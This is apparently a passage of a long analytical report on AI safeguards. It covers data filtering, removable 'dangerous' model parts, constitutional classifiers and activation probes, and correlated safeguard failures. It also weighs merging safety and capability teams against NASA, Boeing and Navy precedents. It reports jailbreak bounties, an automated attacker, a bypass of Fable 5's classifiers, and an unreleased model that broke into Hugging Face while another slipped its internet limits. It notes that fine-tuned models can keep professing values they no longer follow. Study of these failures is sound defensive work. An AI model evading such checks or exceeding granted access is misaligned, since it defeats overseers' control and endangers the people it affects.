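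Finer filters might preserve more of a model's useful capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports a better balance between suppressing dangerous capabilities and keeping useful ones. But its classifier flags text on a dangerous subject, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model more dangerous.

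### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Some researchers want a model to learn dangerous material, but only in a part that its developer can remove. Critics complain that someone can remove a model's safety behavior and keep its capabilities. This design is meant to use separability for safety, by letting the developer remove the dangerous capability without losing the safety behavior.

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, a method of this kind, in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a successor that divides the model's parameters into a part to keep and a part to remove. Training on dangerous text changes only the part to remove. The method sets that part to zero during training on ordinary text, so the model has to learn to work without it.

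Suppose each part is a single number, with r = 1 and f = 0, and that ordinary training on a dangerous passage would raise r by 0.2 and f by 0.3. Under this method, r stays at 1 and f becomes 0.3, so the developer can later remove the passage's effect by setting f to zero. Without the method, r would be 1.2, and the increase in r would remain after f was set to zero. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, gradient routing allowed more of this leakage because it blocked the training signal at the activations, so some nearby parameters that were supposed to stay unchanged could still learn.

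*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Dangerous text updates only certain target experts, while ordinary text updates only the others. For ordinary text, the method also sets the router's score for the target experts to minus infinity, so the router never selects them and the model learns to process ordinary text without them. Both kinds of text update the router, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

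A company could then give the complete model to approved biologists and release a version without the dangerous part. Anthropic offers a similar choice with Mythos and Fable, but these are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable still has the knowledge. For closed models, *Deep Ignorance* suggests another option: filtering the knowledge out and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

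These methods share some of filtering's weaknesses. If a classifier labels a dangerous document as ordinary, the document's contents go into the part of the model that remains after the dangerous part is removed. The remaining model could presumably still use dangerous information that someone supplies.

### Who controls the pretraining text

A safety team needs a say before pretraining starts if it wants to filter the pretraining text or add 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages, and it may wait months to learn whether its choices worked. This is the best technical argument for the critics' view that how safety work is organized matters.

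But a safety team can influence the data without merging with the research team. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss while its safety organization was still separate. Adding material late in pretraining also makes it easier for separate teams to cooperate, because a team can start from an existing base model and try again if the first attempt fails.

Coordination with post-training may be harder. SafeLM and the model with verdicts both needed matching examples in post-training to keep using what they had learned. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model with good examples became slightly more misaligned during post-training. The researchers think this is because the safety data at that stage covered misuse by people but not misbehavior by the AI. If different teams choose the data for the two stages, they have to agree on what the data covers as well as when to hand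 over the parameters.

### Would it work in larger models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and SafeLM scores barely above chance on general knowledge. Encouragingly, verdicts in pretraining gave the best protection at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also reports that its filter becomes more effective as models grow, but calls for tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

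Other trends suggest the benefits could shrink. In *Beyond Safe Data*, larger models that learned about verdicts only in post-training quickly got better at recognizing unsafe text, though they didn't catch up. Larger models may also be better at working out what a filter removed, or at finding it with a search tool.

The largest test so far, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It studied midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected documents before post-training, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. In its invented setting, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following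 the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Smaller models were also sensitive to conflicting examples, and more midtraining didn't solve the problem. This is evidence against the idea that a large amount of early training material will protect a behavior by itself.

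Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and choosing a crew is very different from refusing to help with a weapon. They also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. The companies' published results are mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic work in which the effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, and OpenAI work in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

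The crew experiment also shows how a company could miss such a loss. In conversation, the model trained on the conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about as often as the other model did. If a company's safety tests only asked the model about its values, repeating them after later fine-tuning would probably not reveal the loss.

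## Are classifiers outside the model weaker for being separate?

Classifiers such as Fable 5's are designed to be separable from the model. If being separable made safety fragile, as the critics claim in the fourth link of their argument, classifiers should be among a company's weakest safeguards.

### One request, several checks

Claude Fable 5's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Something the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, such as part of the code attached to a question about why a program keeps crashing.

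In the simplest design, an input classifier scores this material before the main model answers. If the score is low enough, the model starts writing, and an output classifier scores the answer as it appears. The system stops the answer if that score gets too high. Fable 5's check for hacking has two stages, according to Anthropic's system card. A probe on the main model's activations screens every request and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the request.

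In autumn 2026, Anthropic's own apps rerouted blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. Companies that build products on Claude have to set up this rerouting themselves.

### Training a classifier from written rules

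*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team trained its input and output classifiers. The team started from a "constitution", which here means a list of what to allow and block, not the document about Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals.

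A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated, reworded and disguised many of them so the classifiers would learn to recognize more than a few stock phrasings. They also added ordinary harmless text. The company can change what the classifiers block by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining.

The team invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful questions about a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

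A later version was more practical. The researchers tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons that used kinds of disguise left out of the training data. The model gave harmful answers to 86% of them with safety training alone and to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak against them.

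Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers directly, using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model has a low rate, probably because attackers reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. Still, the classifiers stopped nearly all the attacks that safety training let through. A safety team built these classifiers, which were both the strongest safeguard here and the most separable.

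Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the extra classifiers and Fable 5 with them on ordinary harmful requests in 16 policy areas, and both gave harmless responses about 97% of the time. Fable's new classifiers cover only a few subjects, so in most areas harmless responses have to come from the model's own training.

### Reading the model's own activations

An output classifier that sees only the answer can't tell whether "Heat the mixture gently for an hour, then strain it" comes from a soup recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This roughly halved the rate of serious failures but cost 50% more to run.

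To save money, they had a cheap classifier screen every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Cost | Real requests refused |
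|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests.

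The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38% in 2025. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of real requests, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the newest one.

The probe is cheap because the main model has already done most of the work. With a for the activations, w for a list of learned weights and b for a constant, the probe computes

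score = w · a + b

and a standard formula turns the score into a probability of harm. The weights form a direction in activation space, much like the refusal direction, except that the probe only measures activations along it and doesn't change them. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

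A single word can produce a misleading score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also used activations from every layer, because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. In 2025, Anthropic had tested other ways to reuse the main model's computations. The best one added a single layer's worth of computation but slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

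A probe is as separable as any other classifier in the sense that it changes none of the model's parameters, and anyone who runs the model can delete it without affecting the answers. But it depends on one model's activations, so a company has to train a new probe for each model. When Anthropic held a public contest to attack Fable 5's safeguards, it put them around Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5 itself. It could use the same outside classifier, but it had to train another probe.

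Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, moved misuse detection into the model itself. After Claude answers, the system asks it whether the conversation was harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and it should improve as the models do.

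Self-assessment also gives up some independence. If a user has persuaded the model that a harmful request is innocent, the model may make the same mistake in its assessment. The 78% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because it is the rate of agreement with another classifier that might be fooled too. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so its errors can't be entirely the same as theirs.

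### When two layers fail together

If either of two layers can stop a request, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, 1% get through both. If half of the requests that get past the first layer also get past the second, 5% get through. The second layer still helps, but five times as many harmful requests get through as a company that assumed independence would expect.

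The same calculation works with a correlation r between the two layers' misses, where m is the share that each one misses:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times r, so a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce the 5%.

In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, the output classifier let through about a quarter of the attacks that had passed the input classifier (0.5% out of 2%). They don't report the output classifier's miss rate on all the attacks, so we can't tell how strongly the two classifiers' failures were correlated. Cunningham and colleagues studied this more directly by comparing how different detectors scored the same jailbreak attempts. Scores from the probe and an outside classifier were less correlated than scores from two outside classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

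All of these detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's relative independence came from its input, not from a separate team with its own examples. Separate teams may help layers fail in different cases, but they aren't necessary for that.

Miss rates don't multiply across every pair of layers. In the two-stage systems, a request that the first stage clears never reaches the second. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful requests and both had to flag a request to block it, the system would miss 19%, made up of 10% at the first stage and another 9% at the second. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and the second is meant to prevent wrongful blocks and save money. In Cunningham and colleagues' newest system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 requests for each one the system refused.

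Attackers also look for requests that pass every layer, rather than sending average ones, and they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that runs the model itself can at least notice a user whose requests it keeps blocking. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

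Layers can also fail where they connect. During the test of Sharma and colleagues' prototype, a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and recommend testing the system end to end.

### Fast repairs and wrongful blocks

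In Fable 5, a public product that uses the newer design, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on one hacking test, after 27 steps on average. A single step in a long task can look like ordinary programming, so the safeguards may need to process a fair number of steps before the purpose becomes clear.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do, so Fable's low rate reflects its safeguards, not a lack of skill.

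Researchers have still got past layered safeguards, including Fable 5's. After Amazon reported one such bypass, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in the report. By June 30, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

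Anthropic made this repair in under three weeks by adding a classifier outside the model, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. This "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, was meant to ensure that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous.

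The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked because Anthropic thought that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that this cut biology reroutes by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus 5.

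A separate classifier is also easier to test before anyone relies on it. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted what it would have blocked. To test a change in the model's own refusals this way, they would have had to retrain the model and run it on the same requests.

Wrongful blocks are hard to avoid when few requests are harmful. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks about 500, so more than four in five blocked requests are harmless. The one-in-10,000 figure is made up, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.

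Anthropic hasn't published such a breakdown for Fable 5. The figure it gave at launch, less than 5% of sessions, includes both rightful and wrongful blocks. According to Anthropic's support page, as of September 2026, wrongful blocks were least common for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI models. Hacking isn't on that list. Anthropic also charges for many blocked requests in the listed categories, even when the block comes before Fable has written anything.

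The loudest complaints were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. At first, Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced AI models and didn't tell users it was doing so. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible, but warned that more requests might be wrongly blocked. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. The narrower safeguard would have inconvenienced fewer people, but those affected wouldn't have known why their answers were worse.

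Rerouting also makes the model harder to evaluate. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5, because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A low score might then reflect the weaker Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

### When users hold the parameters

All of these results depend on Anthropic running the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier with it, and a hospital or school might well install both, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the classifier out.

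Probes offer no more protection here, because a probe reads the inside of the model but is a separate calculation that a downloader can skip. Rerouting and account bans are also impossible, since no company sees the requests. The only remaining safeguards are the behavior trained into the parameters and the absence of any dangerous knowledge the developer managed to keep out of them.

Closed models aren't entirely free of this problem. Someone could use Fable 5's answers to train another model and release it without safeguards, which is why one of Fable's classifiers looks for attempts to copy its abilities. Theft would be worse, because anyone who stole Fable 5's parameters could use its hacking capabilities without having to get past its classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that Fable 5 without its safeguards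 has the same hacking capabilities as Mythos.

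## What is gained and lost when safety and capability teams merge?

AI companies use the word "safety" for two jobs, and merging safety and capability teams can help with one and harm the other. The first job is to build safe behavior into a model by choosing its training text, writing example answers and setting its rewards, which requires working closely with everyone else who trains the model. The second is to judge whether the finished model is safe enough to release. The people who do this need to be free to reject a release, which is hard when their own boss wants it to go ahead.

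### The case for merging

When OpenAI moved its safety teams under research in July 2026, Mark Chen told staff in a memo that "the demands on safety continue to increase" and pointed to faster training and shorter release cycles, according to Zeff. If, hypothetically, passing a model from one team to another and back took two weeks, it would use up about 8% of a six-month release cycle but a third of a six-week one, so a company that releases models often will want fewer handovers.

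Chen's other argument, as The Next Web summarized it, was that merging the teams gives safety staff a say in decisions about a model from the start, instead of making them a final checkpoint before launch. Early involvement matters most when a model has to learn safe behavior during training for something else. For example, OpenAI penalizes unauthorized actions within exercises that teach a model to code or hack. A separate safety team could design such a penalty, but it would have to persuade the people running those exercises to use it, even if it slowed the model's progress. Pretraining data raises the same problem because it often works best with matching examples in post-training.

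Separate teams can also lack influence. When Jan Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

These are good arguments for merging the people who build safety measures with those who build capabilities, but weaker arguments for including the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. A faster release cycle also leaves less time for testing and makes every delay more noticeable. The Next Web reports the critics' main objection, that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

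### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose a model has a chance u of being unsafe when it reaches the reviewers. They find the problem with probability d, and finding it stops the release with probability b. Then

P(unsafe release) = u × (1 − d × b)

Merging should lower u, because safety staff can influence training, and raise d, because reviewers know more about how the model was made. But it may also lower b. The figures in the table are made up.

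| Arrangement | u | d | b | Unsafe releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 20% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Merged, managers often heed reviewers | 15% | 80% | 50% | 9% |
| Merged, managers seldom heed reviewers | 15% | 80% | 20% | 12.6% |
| Merged builders, separate reviewers with full access | 15% | 80% | 90% | 4.2% |

In this example, whether merging helps depends on how much power the reviewers lose to stop a release. The last arrangement does best, but only if reviewers who work apart from the builders can still see everything the builders see.

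### The case for independence

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 advanced model launches. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should work more like airlines or nuclear plants, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that "the occasional and inevitable human error" doesn't lead to disaster. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarized the essay.

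Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures get bigger as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). An irreversible failure may leave no chance to learn from it.

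iFeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese column about the essay, describes one of its examples. After an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI strengthened its controls. Then another model, still in training, got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as OpenAI had designed it to. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system.

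None of this is a direct argument for separate teams, since Robinson thought the deeper problem was OpenAI's culture, and a company could build redundant safeguards with merged teams. But a second check adds little if it misses the same problems as the first. Two reviewers who work for the same manager and face the same launch date may well overlook, or excuse, the same problem.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The reply addresses redundancy more than independence, although outside testers provide some of both.

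According to the same article, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. This was nearly three months after the merger, so a safety organization placed under research doesn't always lose the power to stop a release. But one case can't show how often warnings are ignored, and a clear failure on a test the company chose is easier to act on than a reviewer's unproven suspicion.

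Splitting up risk assessment could also cause problems. The main concern in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) is that "no single team now holds the whole picture" at OpenAI, since different people now handle biological and cyber risks. They all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, so much depends on whether Jain has the time and staff to consider the risks together.

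Google's transfer of its responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs raises a different problem, because the team could lose access to the models without gaining any freedom to criticize them. According to DIGITIMES, staff worried about both the team's independence and its ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. On an organization chart, the team is now further from the people who build the models, but its new department defends the company's interests to governments and so has its own reasons to prefer favorable findings.

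### Safety staff at NASA

William Saunders, a researcher who left OpenAI before Robinson, had also wanted the company to learn from older industries. He hoped it would be more like NASA's Apollo program, which had enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after an explosion. Futurism's *Safety Theater* notes that a journalist reminded Saunders of Apollo's safety lapses. He answered that no new technology is free of risk, and that the company should take all reasonable steps to reduce it.

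NASA's later history is more useful for comparing ways to organize safety work. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The damage let hot gas into the wing on the way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam.

While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by expecting engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings, but this did little good because they mostly went along with the analysis instead of questioning it.

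The Columbia board traced part of this to money. The shuttle program paid for much of its own safety work, so safety staff depended on the managers they were supposed to challenge. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, another commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but the Columbia board found that it lacked this authority and that safety work still relied on the programs for funding.

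The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. It would set technical standards, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an abnormal event, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also analyze hazards throughout the shuttle's life, not only before launch. An AI company could likewise give an independent reviewer access from the start of pretraining.

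### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer match for merged teams, because some of the people who evaluated the aircraft worked for the company that built it. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading caused a software system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve new aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing, for example, pays the salaries of employees who represent the FAA. The argument for delegating is that company engineers know the aircraft and can examine it early, which resembles OpenAI's argument for merging safety and capability teams.

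In September 2020, the final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that delegation had created conflicts of interest, and that some of these representatives had failed to pass important information to the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In the formula above, d was fairly high inside Boeing, but b was low.

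The FAA had the opposite problem. It didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it properly, according to an October 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing had expanded what the system could do during development, and different officials received only fragments of information about it. The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, but an independent reviewer also needs to understand a system well enough to find reasons to object.

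A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the approval system was generally effective and that delegation should continue. Congress kept delegation later that year, but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and made it illegal for the company to interfere with their work. The representatives therefore stay close to the engineers whose work they review, while the law tries to protect their freedom to object.

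### How AI differs from spacecraft and airliners

Aircraft inspectors have a definite standard to check, because FAA guidance asks manufacturers to show that a failure likely to cause a crash would happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No comparable standard exists for language models. Robinson argued that the industry hasn't even fully defined alignment, which makes it hard to say what an independent authority would enforce. A reviewer might have to invent the standard as well as apply it. That requires research skills, and AI companies mostly employ people with those skills on their research teams.

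Unlike aircraft, AI models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Robinson warned that they are getting better at noticing tests, so a model may pass and then act differently in use. An outside reviewer who sees only the model's answers has less evidence for judging whether this will happen than someone with access to its training and activations. This favors embedded staff, or at least independent reviewers with unusually deep access.

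The timing differs too. An airliner is dangerous mainly once it carries passengers, so approval before then is early enough. But the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a reviewer who judged only releases would have been too late. An AI reviewer would also need authority over training runs and internal use. Approving the 737 MAX took about five years, whereas AI companies may release several models in a single year.

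Trial and error is also easier to defend for some AI products than for aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly add a classifier or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can't do either for an open-weight model, and it can't undo damage a model has already caused. Robinson's objection is strongest in those two cases.

Finally, the FAA is a government agency, while an AI company's internal reviewers work for the company. Japan Today reported that after a White House meeting in autumn 2026, leading AI executives said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. A release reviewer inside an AI company is therefore more like NASA's safety staff, who worked for the same agency as its managers, than like the FAA.

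### What responsible-AI staff report

Interview studies give some idea of how these arrangements work in practice, but they mostly cover staff who work on fairness and ethics, not those who train models to refuse.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations. A common complaint was that companies reacted to problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Interviewees also described unclear accountability, and performance measures that left out their work. Some did this work in addition to their official jobs. People in this position may spot a problem early but have no authority to get it fixed.

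*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches, and found it hard to express ethical concerns in the numbers that managers used to set goals. As a result, they often had to rely on personal persuasion, and took a personal risk when they raised a concern.

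Frequent reorganizations also made their work harder, because they lost touch with people who knew the product and had to build new relationships. Supporters of merging seldom mention this drawback. A merger may improve access in the long run, but a company that reorganizes its safety staff every year may never see that benefit.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) used interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies to study how people in different roles work together on fairness. Participants spent much of their effort explaining problems to colleagues in other roles. With few resources or incentives for this work, they often attached fairness checks to something the company already required, such as a privacy review. This gave them some of the authority that their own positions lacked.

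All three studies found that access without authority is frustrating and often ineffective. But they can't show whether merged or separate teams do better, because none of them compared otherwise similar companies with different structures. People who agree to talk about such work may also be more dissatisfied or more committed than their colleagues. None of the studies tested whether a model's safety behavior was easy to remove.

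### Embedded builders and a separate reviewer

A company can put the people who build safe behavior in its research teams and still give the release decision to someone who doesn't answer to the head of research. The Columbia board pointed to a program with a similar division, the US Navy's SUBSAFE, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Submarine project managers can't waive safety requirements unless separate technical and safety staff agree. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the program began, though better engineering is surely part of the reason.

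Parts of this design already exist at AI companies. Google's assurance testers work outside the model development team. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group helps decide what to do about test results, but the specialists who assess dangerous capabilities ultimately report to a head of research. A company could strengthen this design by having its board appoint the reviewer, paying for the work from a separate budget, and requiring written reasons whenever anyone overrules a warning. The reviewer would also need early access to training data, unfinished models and past failures, to avoid missing important information as the FAA did with MCAS.

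No published evidence links this design to safety behavior that is harder to remove. In the nearest experiment, by Srinivasan and colleagues, a team of AI agents wrote a safer program when one of them was responsible for safety and could change any file. However, that agent was a builder with authority, and the researchers didn't test how easily the safety could be removed.

A separate reviewer could still affect how durable the safeguards are through the tests it requires. For example, it could make the release of an open-weight model depend on how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, which is roughly how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss. The builders could then train the model on more varied refusals or filter its pretraining data, or the company could keep the weights private.
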